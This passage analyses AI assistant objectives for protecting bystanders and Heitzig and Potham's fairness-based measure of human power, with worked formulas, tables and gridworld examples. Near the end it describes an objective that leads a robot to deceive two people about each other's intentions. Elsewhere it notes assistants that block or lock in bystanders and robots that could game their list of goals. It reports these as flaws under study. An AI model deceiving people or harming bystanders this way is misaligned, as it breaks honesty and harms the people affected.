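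So maximizing the sum mostly brought the bystander back to about where a random assistant would have left them. In the original hallway grid, though, both people had more empowerment and more reward than with a random assistant. The user still got less than from an assistant that served only them, and Yang and colleagues doubt that a personal assistant with this objective does its job. Their earlier conference abstract was more optimistic and described extensions of empowerment that let an assistant "empower one person without harming another".

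Whether the user's loss is an objection to using the sum depends on whom the assistant is for. If a hospital runs one robot for everybody on a ward, giving a patient's neighbour equal weight seems right, even if it makes the service somewhat slower for the patient. Somebody who buys a robot to help them get around their own flat could reasonably expect it to put them first, but not to the point of shutting their flatmate in a corridor.

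#### Weights between zero and one

The revision distinguishes the problem it studies from the more general objective $J_U+\lambda J_B$. At $\lambda=0$ the assistant ignores the bystander, and at $\lambda=1$ it counts them as much as the user. The experiments cover only these two ends of the range.

The weight limits how much the bystander can lose. If $\pi_A$ maximises the weighted sum, it must score at least as well as the reference policy, so

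$$J_U(\pi_A)+\lambda J_B(\pi_A)\;\ge\;J_U(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and rearranging gives

$$D_B\;\le\;\frac{J_U(\pi_A)-J_U(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\lambda}.$$

With equal weights, the bystander can't lose more bits than the user gains. With $\lambda=1/4$, the bystander can lose up to four bits for each bit the user gains. No finite weight rules out a loss, which fits the finding that some bystanders still lost a little under the equal-weight sum. Both limits are guaranteed only if training finds the best policy and the empowerment estimates are correct.

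A low weight may still be enough to prevent much of the harm in the hallway. The assistant there could have helped the user just as well by stepping aside, so even $\lambda=0.01$ would make stepping aside the better choice. In practice the weight has to be large enough that errors in the estimates don't hide the difference. A higher weight matters when the two people's interests conflict. The user's reward fell at $\lambda=1$, but we can't tell from that how much of the bystander's protection the assistant could have provided without lowering it. Running all 106 layouts with another weight to find out would take about an hour and 40 minutes on a single graphics card, because training all three agents on one layout with one objective takes 55 seconds.

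A designer could also set a limit instead of a weight, and have the assistant maximise $J_U$ as long as the bystander's total doesn't fall below what they would have with the reference assistant. The reference policy always satisfies this limit, so the assistant always has at least one permitted policy, whereas a ban on every action that reduces someone's options can leave it with no permitted action. But the limit guarantees the bystander only what they would have with the reference assistant, so if that assistant acts at random and can freeze people, the limit would allow a good deal of freezing.

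#### Several bystanders

Neither paper tests the sum with more than one bystander. In the revision's example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. Suppose there are three rooms, each available for eight one-hour slots, and the assistant reserves ten of the 24 slots in case the manager needs one. Each of nine colleagues then has 14 slots to choose from instead of 24 and loses 0.78 bits. Suppose also that the manager gains 1 bit, because without the reservations only half of the slots would still be free when the manager tried to book.

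With equal weights, the colleagues' combined loss of 7 bits outweighs the manager's gain, so the assistant doesn't reserve the rooms. It would reserve them only if each colleague's weight were below about one-seventh. But with equal weights, the manager's assistant would also act against the manager whenever the colleagues together gained slightly more than the manager lost. For example, it would let its user lose 1.9 bits if ten bystanders could each gain 0.2 bits.

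The designer could keep the user's share constant by giving all the bystanders together a weight of 1, divided equally among them. Each of the nine colleagues then has a weight of one-ninth, their combined loss counts as 0.78 bits, and the assistant reserves the rooms. If the assistant locked one colleague out of all 24 slots, that person would lose 4.58 bits, but the objective would count this as only 0.51, so a gain of 1 bit for the manager would justify it. Equal weights for everyone can make the assistant work against its own user when there are many bystanders, while a fixed total for the bystanders makes each of them easier to sacrifice as their number grows.

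#### Knowing what each bystander can do

The 2025 paper raises a more practical objection to the sum. To calculate a bystander's empowerment, the assistant must know which actions that person can take and what those actions do. Yang and colleagues consider this a strong and potentially unrealistic assumption when there are several bystanders. Even for a single user, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists access to the human's actions as one of its main limitations, since a robot may be unable to observe them. A visitor in the corridor may not share the user's reason to teach the assistant what they can do, and may never have agreed to be near it.

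If the assistant is wrong about what a bystander can do, its objective will be wrong too. If it assumes that everyone can step over a low box, it will calculate that a box across the hallway doesn't reduce the bystander's empowerment. The sum then won't protect a bystander in a wheelchair, however much weight it gives them. The agent that overlooked the next cook's peanut allergy made the same mistake.

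The assistant could treat everybody except itself as a single human instead of modelling each person separately. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that its single-human objective amounts to maximising the empowerment of all the other agents. This removes the need for weights, but the objective then measures the group's joint capacity, which can rise while one person is stuck behind a gate, as it did for Ada and Ben.

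A bystander's possible actions are easy to list in a grid, but it is less clear which actions to list when an assistant works with language. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of assistants built around one user, counts people as *non-users* even if an assistant only senses them in a shared space or has information about them. If a developer's coding assistant changes a server setting that a colleague's program depends on, the relevant actions are whatever the colleague might have tried to do with that program. The assistant may have no record of the colleague, in which case no weight in its objective can protect them.

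## An objective for human power derived from fairness axioms

In the objectives so far, the designer chooses how to combine people (equal weights, a caring coefficient, a limit on losses) and then finds out how the assistant behaves. In their August 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham instead start with properties, or axioms, that a fair measure of human power should have, and work out which formulas satisfy them.

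They also replace empowerment with goal-based power, which depends on how many possible goals a person could attain and how reliably. The idea follows the capability approach to welfare, associated with Amartya Sen, which evaluates people's circumstances by what they can do and be.

In this framework, the robot's model of the world can include any number of people, and every sequence of events in it ends without repeating a state. The robot isn't told what anyone wants and doesn't try to infer it. For each person, it has a list of possible goals and a prediction of how that person would behave with each goal. It uses these to score each goal, then each person, then everyone at one moment, then a whole future, and finally all the futures that might follow.

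### The chance of attaining one goal

A goal $g$ is a set of states, for example all the states in which the person is in the library. The *capability* of person $h$ to attain it from state $s$ is

$$C_h^g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in g,\\ 0 & \text{if the model ends in } s \text{ and } s\notin g,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The average is over the next state $s'$, assuming that $h$ pursues $g$, the others pursue their own goals and the robot follows its policy. Capability is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. With $\gamma_h=0.9$, a person who is sure to reach the library in three steps has a capability of $0.9^3\approx0.73$ for that goal. If they reach it in three steps half the time and otherwise never, their capability is 0.36.

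The axioms determine only part of this formula. They require capability to depend only on the probabilities of what happens, to be 1 when the goal already holds and 0 when the person can't reach it, and otherwise to rise continuously with the capabilities in the possible next states. Together with an independence condition borrowed from the theory of risky choice, these requirements imply that capability is some transformed average of its next-step values, but not that it is the ordinary average multiplied by a discount factor. Heitzig and Potham considered adding axioms to determine which average to use, but decided it was "more honest to make a pragmatic choice" of the simplest form.

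Capability depends on what the person would do. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person can use an interface to reach either of two goals with probability 0.9. Somebody then swaps the outputs, and the person doesn't notice and keeps using the interface as before. Their actions influence the outcome as much as they did before the swap (0.9 bits), but their capability for each goal falls from 0.9 to 0. If the person noticed the swap and adapted, both capabilities would return to 0.9, so the accuracy of the robot's estimate depends on how well it predicts what the person will do.

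### One person's power

Individual power combines the capabilities for all of a person's possible goals:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_h^g(s)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1.$$

With $\zeta=2$ and no discounting, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has $\log_2(1^2+1^2)=1$ bit. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, can reach each of four goals with probability ½, which gives $\log_2(4\times\tfrac14)=0$ bits. The table adds the hall with eight doors, where each room is a goal.

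| Situation | Capabilities | Empowerment | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain outcomes | 1 for each of 2 goals | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two coin tosses | ½ for each of 4 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Eight reliable doors | 1 for each of 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Each door leads to its own room or the next | ½ for each of 8 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Every door leads to a random room | ⅛ for each of 8 | 0 bits | 0 bits | −3 bits |

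With $\zeta=1$, individual power equals empowerment in these five cases, but not in general. Heitzig and Potham prove only that, for a single choice by a fully rational person, individual power is at least as large as empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the two in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 one-step situations. Ranking the situations by empowerment and by individual power (at $\zeta=1$) gave an average rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, so there were no useless toggles, which would have made the rankings differ more.

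Each part of the formula comes from different axioms. Relabeling the goals must not change power, and a goal that is equally attainable in two states must not affect which state ranks higher. With continuity, these axioms imply that power depends on a sum $\sum_g f(C_h^g)$. Delaying all goals alike must not change any ranking, so $f$ must be a positive power, a negative power or a logarithm. The last two are undefined at zero, the capability of an unattainable goal, which leaves only a positive power. The logarithm outside the sum follows from additivity, which requires that if somebody's life consists of two unrelated parts and each goal pairs one aim from each part, their power is the sum of their power in the two parts.

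Heitzig and Potham require $\zeta>1$ because they think a person with a few dependable options is more powerful than one with many unreliable ones. This seems reasonable, but it also rewards inequality between one person's goals. With $\zeta=2$, for example, changing a person's capabilities for two goals from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the sum of squares from 0.5 to 0.82. The same paper treats inequality between people as a loss, yet the robot could gain by making a person's easy goal easier and a difficult one more difficult.

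They suggest $\zeta=2$ because it makes two opposite cases symmetric. With eight reliable doors, the person alone determines the room and has 3 bits of power. When every door leads to a random room, chance alone determines the room, and $\zeta=2$ is the only exponent that gives −3 bits. This symmetry is more an attractive property than a compelling reason to choose $\zeta=2$.

### The step across people

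The score for everybody at one moment is

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},\qquad \xi>0.$$

When the inequality aversion parameter $\xi$ is 1, four people with 3 bits of power each have $P=-\log_2(4\times\tfrac18)=1$. The sum inside the logarithm measures disempowerment, because each person adds an amount that shrinks as their power grows. The minus sign makes $P$ larger when the sum is smaller.

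The table lists the axioms behind this formula, with rules from the earlier examples that violate them.

| Axiom | In plain words | Violated by |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Exchanging two people's power changes nothing | Weights attached to named people |
| Continuity and strict increase | A tiny change has a tiny effect, and any gain to anyone counts | The minimum, leximin |
| Independence | A person with the same power under both alternatives doesn't affect which is better | Weights by rank, the minimum |
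| Disempowerment focus | Adding somebody with unlimited power leaves the score unchanged | Sum of counts, sum of bits |
| Delay invariance | Delaying everyone's goals alike doesn't change a ranking | Product of bits |
| Inequality aversion | Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their order, is an improvement | Sum of counts, sum of bits |
| Limited trade-off | Some losses are too severe for any gain to one equally powerful person to make up | Sum of counts, sum of bits |

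Anonymity, continuity and independence again lead to a sum, $\sum_h f(I_h)$, with the same increasing function $f$ for everyone. This still allows many choices of $f$, including $f(x)=x$, which gives the plain sum of bits.

Delay invariance removes most of them. A delay multiplies every capability by the same factor $\gamma$, and because individual power is a logarithm, everybody loses the same number of bits, $\zeta\log_2(1/\gamma)$. So changing everyone's power by an equal number of bits must never change which of two situations ranks higher. The product of bits fails here, as it did in the building when two lamps for everybody reversed the verdict on locking the fourth person in. Apart from constants, only three types of function remain:

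$$f(x)=2^{\xi x},\qquad f(x)=x,\qquad f(x)=-2^{-\xi x}.$$

The first gives the sum of option counts when $\xi=1$ and outcomes are certain, and the second gives the sum of bits. The third satisfies the axiom because if everyone loses $d$ bits, each term is multiplied by $2^{\xi d}$, so the order of any two totals stays the same.

In the published proof, either inequality aversion or limited trade-off is then enough to rule out the sum of bits. The sum violates inequality aversion because it stays the same when the earlier transfer turns 5 and 1 bits into 4 and 2. It violates limited trade-off because a large enough gain to one person can make up for any loss to another. The negative exponential satisfies both axioms. With $\xi=1$, the transfer raises $P$ from 0.91 to 1.68.

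The disempowerment focus axiom rules out the sum of bits even without the other two axioms. It requires the total to stay the same when someone with unlimited power is added, but a sum of bits becomes infinite. Of the three functions, only the negative exponential has terms that shrink to zero as power grows. A designer who wants to keep the sum of bits would therefore have to reject all three axioms, not just the two that mention inequality or trade-offs.

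The last condition, which produces the outer logarithm, requires that when there is only one person, their score for two unrelated parts of life together equals the sum of their scores for each part. Heitzig and Potham point out that this can't hold for several people because the exponential is not linear.

When the group is fixed and outcomes are certain, $P$ ranks situations the same way as the isoelastic rule with $\alpha=-\xi$, so it lies between the sum of bits ($\xi$ near 0) and the minimum ($\xi$ very large). Oddly, adding a person with finite power always lowers the score, because each one adds some disempowerment. At $\xi=1$, eight people with 3 bits each score 0, and sixteen score −1. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics in very large applications.

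$P$ also depends only on what individuals can do. The paper suggests, but doesn't develop, an alternative that would assign power to groups as well, based on their ability to attain collective goals.

### Adding up over time and uncertain futures

The score for one complete future is

$$T=-\log_2\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)},$$

where $\gamma_r$ is the robot's own discount factor. The number $\eta$ sets how strongly the robot prefers power that is steady over time. Ignoring discounting and taking $\eta=1$, two periods with $P=4$ give $T=3$. Periods with $P=1$ and $P=7$ have the same total but give $T\approx0.98$.

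The robot then combines the futures that might follow from the current state:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-\rho T}\big].$$

Here $\rho$ expresses aversion to uncertainty. With $\rho=1$, a certain $T=3$ gives $L=3$, and an even chance of 1 or 5 gives about 1.91. A value of 1 also has a practical advantage, because only then does the objective satisfy the kind of step-by-step equation that reinforcement learning relies on:

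$$-2^{-L(s)}=-2^{-\eta P(s)}+\gamma_r\,\mathbb{E}\big[-2^{-L(s')}\big].$$

The robot can then treat $-2^{-\eta P}$ as an ordinary reward and learn to maximise its discounted sum.

Heitzig and Potham combine power across people first and then across time. One could instead work out each person's lifetime power first and then combine people. They chose their order partly because it produces the reward above, and partly because it gives a figure for the power of everybody alive at one moment, so generations can be compared. Climate economists use the same order.

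### Acting on the score

The robot doesn't simply take the action with the highest score. It chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$2^{\beta_r Q(s,a)},\qquad Q(s,a)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\mid a\big].$$

If one action scores one bit more than another, the robot is $2^{\beta_r}$ times as likely to choose it, or 32 times at $\beta_r=5$. A high $\beta_r$ makes the robot less likely to take actions the score correctly rates as harmful, but a low $\beta_r$ limits the damage when the score is wrong, because the model is inaccurate or because the score omits some aspect of power that people care about. The authors consider such omissions almost certain.

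Choosing softly also has a drawback, because every available action keeps some probability. In a supplement to Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, the robot opens boxes of switches, some of which might destroy the world. With a finite $\beta_r$, it will eventually press one of those if it has enough opportunities. They suggest that a robot could plan with a low $\beta_r$, so that it accounts for its own future mistakes and avoids such boxes, but act with a higher one.

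Another safeguard is meant to protect people who come to depend on the robot. The designer adds a small chance at each step that the robot breaks down, so that arrangements which leave people helpless without it score badly. The designer can also add a chance that the robot becomes corrupted and starts to *minimise* human power.

### Menus, confirmations and a pill

Because capability reflects human error, the robot has a reason not to offer unlimited options. Suppose it can give one person a menu of $k$ items, each of which fulfils a different goal, and the person is $e^{\beta_h}$ times as likely to pick the item they want as any particular other item. Individual power is then highest at

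$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

With $\beta_h=3$ and $\zeta=2$ this gives 19 items, whereas an assistant that maximised empowerment would add items without end. With 19 items, the person picks the right one only 53% of the time. Five items would raise this to 83%, but the robot chooses the longer menu because it scores 2.4 bits and the shorter one scores 1.8. For any long menu chosen this way, the success rate is about $(\zeta-1)/\zeta$. If a menu is a fair test, $\zeta=2$ looks low, since a designer who wanted people to succeed 90% of the time would need a $\zeta$ of about 10.

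The robot also asks for confirmation when people sometimes make mistakes. Suppose the person gives the wrong command, or the wrong answer to a confirmation request, 10% of the time, and each exchange adds a 1% discount. Acting on the first command gives a capability of about 0.89 for each of two goals. Asking once raises it to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly, so the robot asks once. In the 2025 version, the robot asked twice because the calculation didn't discount the first round.

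Commitments can also raise a person's power. In another example from 2025, the robot can carry out one of two tasks, and the person wants one of them. If the robot just does one, one goal comes true and the person has 0 bits of power. If it labels two buttons and commits to obeying them, a person who makes no mistakes has 1 bit. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled but privately decides what each will do, the person has to guess and has −1 bit when $\zeta=2$. So the robot labels the buttons, and it doesn't need to know which task the person wants.

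A less comfortable example is a pill that puts the person into a permanent coma. Having the pill adds a goal the person could attain, but taking it would remove nearly all the others. With 100 goals normally within reach and $\gamma_r=0.99$, the robot hands over the pill only if the chance that the person takes it at any step is below about one in a million. That may be right for this pill, but the calculation doesn't depend on the person's reasons, and the same reasoning applies to any irreversible choice that closes off most of what a person could otherwise do.

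### What the axioms prove

Strictly speaking, the theorems establish which formulas fit the axioms, and the designer still has to supply several parts of the objective.

| Step | What the proofs establish | What the authors choose |
|---|---|---|
| One goal | Capability is a transformed average of its next-step values | An ordinary average times $\gamma_h$ |
| One person | The logarithm of a sum of powers, with ζ above 1 | The value of ζ |
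| Everybody now | The logarithm of a sum of negative exponentials | The value of ξ |
| One future | A discounted sum of linear or exponential terms | η above 0, and its value |
| Uncertain futures | An average of linear or exponential terms | ρ above 0, and its value |
| Action | No particular policy | The soft policy and $\beta_r$ |

The entry for $\eta$ follows the paper's account, but the axioms determine more than the paper claims. One requires that adding a final moment at which everybody has unlimited power leaves the score unchanged. A linear total or a positive exponential would become infinite, so only $\eta>0$ is possible. No comparable axiom covers uncertainty, so a designer who preferred a plain average of $T$, or even favored gambling, could accept every axiom.

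Two of the conditions also conflict. The 2026 paper requires that in every state at least one of a person's goals already holds, which gives that goal a capability of exactly 1. Delay invariance, the axiom that produces the exponential form, compares states in which *every* capability is below 1 because of a delay. No such state exists under this requirement, so the axiom, taken literally, never applies. The requirement also rules out negative individual power, but the symmetry argument for $\zeta=2$ relies on negative values, and the proof for groups lets power take any value. This can probably be fixed. The 2025 version requires only that every possible history fulfils some goal eventually, and a condition like that allows delays. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the requirement and assume that no goal holds at the start.

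The list of goals matters as much as any parameter. If the list includes tea sixteen times, once for each cup in the cupboard, being able to have tea is worth 4 bits. Being able to choose among coffee, juice and water is worth only 1.58, so a robot that could stock only one shelf would stock the tea. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such lists leave room for distortion and manipulation. They suggest counting every state of the world model as a goal, at least where each state has only one possible history. But they warned in their earlier paper that identifying goals with single states works badly when someone refines the model, since finer states mean more goals. They also consider weighting each goal by how plausible it is for this person. That would correct for the repeated tea goals, but it would bring back some of the guessing about goals that the approach is meant to avoid.

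Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, warn that a robot maximising individual power "can game that choice" of goals, and they have announced a separate manuscript on the problem. They do not claim that the measure is a safe objective on its own.

Even without these difficulties, accepting the result means accepting the axioms, several of which are moral judgments. The limited trade-off and disempowerment focus axioms together imply that the most powerful people should get almost no weight. Heitzig and Potham concede that some of their axioms may seem extreme and defend them by appealing to minimal individual rights. Someone who disagrees can still use the derivation to identify which axiom to reject.

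### From the 2025 version to the 2026 one

The formulas in Heitzig and Potham's August 2025 paper are nearly the same, but they got there by a looser route. They called the logarithm in individual power "somewhat arbitrary", and took the exponential across people from a family that economists commonly use to express aversion to inequality. The robot's reward was

$$U_r(s)=-\Big(\sum_h X_h(s)^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta},\qquad X_h=2^{I_h},$$

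which equals $-2^{-\eta P}$. The robot maximised the expected discounted sum of this reward, so uncertainty entered as it does in the later version with $\rho=1$.

They also fixed $\xi$ at 1 to protect each person's last choice between two options. If two people have one bit each, the sum inside the brackets is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person's term alone is 1, so the total stays above 1 however much the other person gains. The robot can therefore never improve its score by taking away one person's last choice to benefit one other person. The 2026 paper leaves $\xi$ open and uses it to represent how strong this protection should be.

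The 2026 version weakens the condition on $\eta$. The 2025 version required $\eta$ to be above 1 so that the robot would give a higher score to a future where one person has 1 bit and another has 2, and they swap in the next period, than to a future where both have 1 bit and then both have 2. At $\eta=1$ and $\xi=1$, the two futures tie, apart from discounting. When $\eta$ is below 1, which the 2026 version permits, the second future scores higher.

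The largest change is in what people are assumed to believe about the robot. In 2025 the robot predicted human behaviour by assuming that each person expects it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham didn't think people are that pessimistic. The assumption gives the robot a reason to make commitments, since ruling out bad actions lets people plan with more confidence. It makes no difference in the two-button example, because a person who averaged over the robot's possible actions would also have to guess. The 2026 paper allows any model that predicts people's behaviour from their goals, and shows that committing is still worthwhile when the robot is with one perfectly rational person who considers every action it hasn't ruled out possible.

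### The key and the door

The 2025 version includes the only experiment with the objective in either paper. A person in a small gridworld wants to reach a green square, but a locked door blocks the way. The robot doesn't know about the square. Every open cell is a possible goal, and the robot can pick up a key and unlock the door. The experiment used $\zeta=2$, $\xi=1$, $\eta=1.1$ and $\beta_r=5$, with both discount factors at 0.99.

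In the first phase of training, the program learned how the person would walk to each possible goal, with extra reward for getting closer. In the second, it kept those predictions fixed while the robot learned from changes in the person's power. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot fetched the key, went to the door, unlocked it and moved aside so that the person could get through.

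The robot's most interesting step is getting out of the way, since a robot rewarded only for opening doors would have no reason to do it. But the experiment didn't compare this objective with any other. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained altruistic agents that also opened a door and cleared a path using a simple count of reachable states, so the result is no evidence that goal-based power works better than simpler measures.

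The experiment also doesn't test aggregation, because it included only one person. With one person, the reward is $-X^{-\xi\eta}$, or $-X^{-1.1}$ here. It rises with that person's power for any positive $\xi$ and $\eta$, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

Scaling up is the other open problem. In a small world without repeated states, a program can calculate everything exactly by working backwards from the end. The 2025 paper outlines a version with neural networks for larger worlds. The authors expect the first phase to settle on stable values. They are less sure about the second, where the robot's policy affects people's capabilities, which determine the robot's reward, which in turn changes the policy.

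When states can repeat, the equations for predicting even one imperfectly rational person may have more than one solution. In the paper's example, the person can stay somewhere good or leave forever. If the robot expects the person to choose carelessly later, staying is worth less now, so the robot also predicts a less careful choice now. At one level of rationality, the equations have three solutions, with the probability of staying at about 0.52, 0.59 or 0.72. The robot's estimate of the person's power then depends on which solution its program finds.

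The 2026 paper avoids this by assuming that states never repeat. It leaves scalable estimation and empirical tests to a follow-up paper, which doesn't appear to have come out as of early December 2026.

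## How the fairness-based objective treats several people

Neither of Heitzig and Potham's papers tests the objective on more than one person, so the figures for the building with four people come from applying the formula by hand. Every door there works, so a person with $c$ options adds a penalty of $c^{-\xi}$ to the sum inside the logarithm, and $P$ rises as the total penalty falls. At $\xi=1$, each penalty is $1/c$.

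| ξ = 1 | Status quo | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option counts | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32, 32, 32, 1 | 32, 32, 32, 7 | 64, 1, 1, 1 |
| Total penalty | 0.5 | 1.094 | 0.237 | 3.016 |
| $P$ | 1 | −0.13 | 2.08 | −1.59 |
| Verdict | | stay | switch | stay |

Only plan 2 beats the status quo. Under plan 1, the locked-in person's penalty is 1, twice the present total for all four, so no gain to the other three could make up for it. The product of bits led to the same three conclusions, but under the fairness-based objective, two lamps for everybody would not change them.

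These results assume the robot always takes the best action. With the soft policy, a robot choosing once between the status quo and plan 1 would still lock in the fourth person about 2% of the time (at $\beta_r=5$ and $\eta=\rho=1$, if the arrangement is permanent).

The result also depends heavily on what the robot believes about the weakest person. If its model wrongly gave the fourth person three rooms under plan 1 instead of one, the total would be 0.43 and the robot would go ahead. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could lead to errors of this kind by producing "convenient" but inaccurate world models that result in wishful thinking, especially about human behaviour.

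Unreliable doors can make the robot prefer to lock everyone in. Suppose every door the fourth person tries leads to a random one of eight rooms, while the other three people have eight reliable doors each. With $\zeta=2$, the fourth person has −3 bits of power and a penalty of 8, so the four penalties total 8.375. If the robot locked all four people in single rooms, each would have 0 bits and a penalty of 1, for a lower total of 4. It would therefore choose to lock them in if it couldn't repair the doors. The 2026 requirement that some goal always holds prevents this by ruling out negative power.

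### How many people outweigh one

In a larger building where everybody starts with 8 rooms, each person who goes from 8 rooms to 32 lowers the total by 3/32, while each person who falls from 8 rooms to 1 raises it by 7/8. It therefore takes at least ten people gaining to outweigh one person's loss, or 68 with $\xi=2$. Under the sum of bits, two would be enough.

A person's gain can remove at most the penalty that person started with. At $\xi=1$, that penalty is 1/8 for somebody with 8 rooms, so seven such people couldn't outweigh the loss even if each received a million rooms. Eight could outweigh it if each ended up with more than 64 rooms.

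Heitzig and Potham prove a general result about the smallest real choice, a choice between two options. Suppose one person and $k$ others have two options each, so that the total penalty is $(k+1)2^{-\xi}$. If the one person loses their last choice, their penalty becomes 1, and the others' penalties can shrink but never quite vanish. The new total is therefore above 1. If the old total was 1 or less, the change must be for the worse, so the person's last choice is safe from any gains to the others when

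$$k\le 2^{\xi}-1.$$

At $\xi=1$, this protects one person against one other, as the 2025 version aimed to do, but not against two. If taking away a third person's last choice lets two others each go from 2 options to 5, the total falls from 1.5 to 1.4, so the robot takes it away. Protecting one person against everybody else in a world of 8 billion people with two options each requires a $\xi$ of about 33.

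Protecting one person's last choice is most demanding when the others have only two options each, because they have a lot to gain. If the others have 1,024 options each, $\xi=1$ protects a last choice against 512 of them, and $\xi=3.31$ protects it against 8 billion. It seems reasonable that the claims of badly off people should be harder to resist than those of well-off people.

But it fits poorly with the idea of minimal individual rights, which Heitzig and Potham use to defend their strong inequality aversion. People don't ordinarily think that someone loses a right as soon as two others would benefit. A designer who takes the defence literally needs a $\xi$ much higher than the 1 used in the 2025 version.

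### The cost of a very high ξ

The next table shows how the protection grows with $\xi$. In the last two columns, everyone starts with 8 rooms and the gainers end up with 32.

| ξ | Other people, with two options each, whose gains can never outweigh a last choice | Gainers who outweigh one fall from 8 rooms to 1 | Gainers who outweigh the loss of one room out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
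| 2 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| 5 | 31 | 32,800 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 1.07 billion | 3 |
| 33 | about 8.6 billion | about 6 × 10²⁹ | 81 |

As $\xi$ grows, the largest penalty dominates the others. Like the isoelastic rule, the formula approaches the minimum, and it rejects plan 2 once $\xi$ exceeds about 10.4. A loss is much harder to justify if the gainers start out better off than the loser. If one person has 8 rooms and everybody else has 16, then at $\xi=33$ it takes about 700 billion gainers to justify taking one of that person's rooms.

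The robot would also impose enormous losses on others to help the worst-off person slightly. Suppose one person has 8 rooms and 8 billion others have 1,024 each. At $\xi=33$, the robot would cut all the others to 16 rooms each if that gave the one person a ninth room.

A very high $\xi$ also brings back the gridlock that arises when the fourth person is stuck at 2 rooms and the other three have 8 each. At $\xi=1$, opening the new wing to those three lowers the total from 0.875 to 0.594, a clear improvement. At $\xi=33$, it lowers the total by less than one part in $10^{19}$, which is too small a change to show up in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. The open wing still ranks above the closed one under the formula, but a robot with the soft policy would choose between them almost at random.

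The parameter can't give everyone a nearly absolute right and also keep the robot willing to make minor trade-offs. Values from about 2 to 5 give sensible results for the building, and with them only a very large group can outweigh a lock-in, but they give no guarantee for a system that affects millions of people.

### Dividing a resource

Heitzig and Potham also analysed how the robot would split a total of $M$ units of some resource between two people. If $m$ units give a person $f(m)$ bits of power, the robot minimises

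$$2^{-\xi f(m)}+2^{-\xi f(M-m)}.$$

Suppose each unit adds one bit of power, as money might if people paid others to make independent choices in their favour. With ten units and $\xi=1$, the total penalty is 1/16 for an even split and just over 1 if one person gets everything. The robot therefore splits the units evenly, as it does whenever each extra unit adds as much power as the one before or less.

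The fairness-based objective can favor an uneven split when each extra unit adds more empowerment than the last. With $f(m)=m^2$ and one unit to share, an even split gives each person a quarter of a bit, and the total that the robot minimizes is 1.68. Giving the whole unit to one person lowers the total to 1.5, so the robot does that. Heitzig and Potham add a small logarithmic term, $f(m)=m^2+0.1\log m$, which heavily penalizes leaving anyone with almost nothing. The robot then gives about 14% to one person and 86% to the other.

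Concentration depends on scarcity as well as on the shape of $f$. With $f(m)=m^2$ and two units, an even split gives a lower total (1) than full concentration (1.0625), so the robot splits evenly. With one unit, it splits evenly only if $\xi$ is above about 3.5. So the formula is least egalitarian when there isn't enough for everyone to gain much, which is also when people are most likely to care about fair shares.

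In a more detailed model in the 2025 paper, the world has many yes-or-no features, each controlled by an agent who flips a coin unless somebody pays one unit for a particular choice. A goal specifies some of the features. Here $f$ has a more complicated shape, but the robot still splits an even number of units equally. But the model computes each person's power from their own units alone, so it ignores the possibility that the two people pay the same agent for opposite choices.

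These examples all assume that both people get the same power from the same resources. If they don't, the robot gives more resources to the person who needs more to get the same power. Suppose Ada gets one bit from each unit and Ben, who has to pay for a ramp wherever he goes, gets half a bit. With 12 units and $\xi=1$, the robot gives Ada 4.67 units and Ben 7.33, which still leaves her with one bit more than him. If the robot maximized the sum of their bits instead, it would give Ada all 12 units.

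### False beliefs that raise everybody's score

Because the objective scores what people can attain, the robot may have a reason to deceive them. In Heitzig and Potham's example, two fully rational people each have a single goal and must either cooperate or defect. The robot can't change the payoffs, but it can decide what each person believes about the other. In the table, the two people are named Ada and Ben, with $\zeta=2$ and $\xi=1$.

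| Beliefs | Actions | Ada's and Ben's chances of success | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada expects Ben to defect, Ben expects Ada to cooperate; both are right | Ada cooperates, Ben defects | 1/3 and 1 | 10 |
| Each expects the other to cooperate; both are wrong | Both defect | 1/6 and 1/6 | 72 |
| Each expects the other to defect; both are wrong | Both cooperate | 3/4 and 3/4 | 3.56 |

If both people have correct beliefs about what the other will do, either one gives way and the other takes advantage. The robot gets a better score if it convinces each of them that the other will defect. Both then cooperate to avoid the worst outcome, and each expects a one-in-three chance of success but actually has a three-in-four chance.

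The objective favours the deception because it scores the outcome without regard to how the robot brought it about, not because it penalises inequality. The minimum and the sum of bits would favour it for the same reason. An honest alternative does nearly as well. If the robot tossed a coin in public to decide who should defect, neither person could gain by ignoring the result. Before the toss, each would have a two-thirds chance, which gives a total penalty of 4.5. The robot in the example can't toss a coin, and it would still choose to deceive them even if it could.

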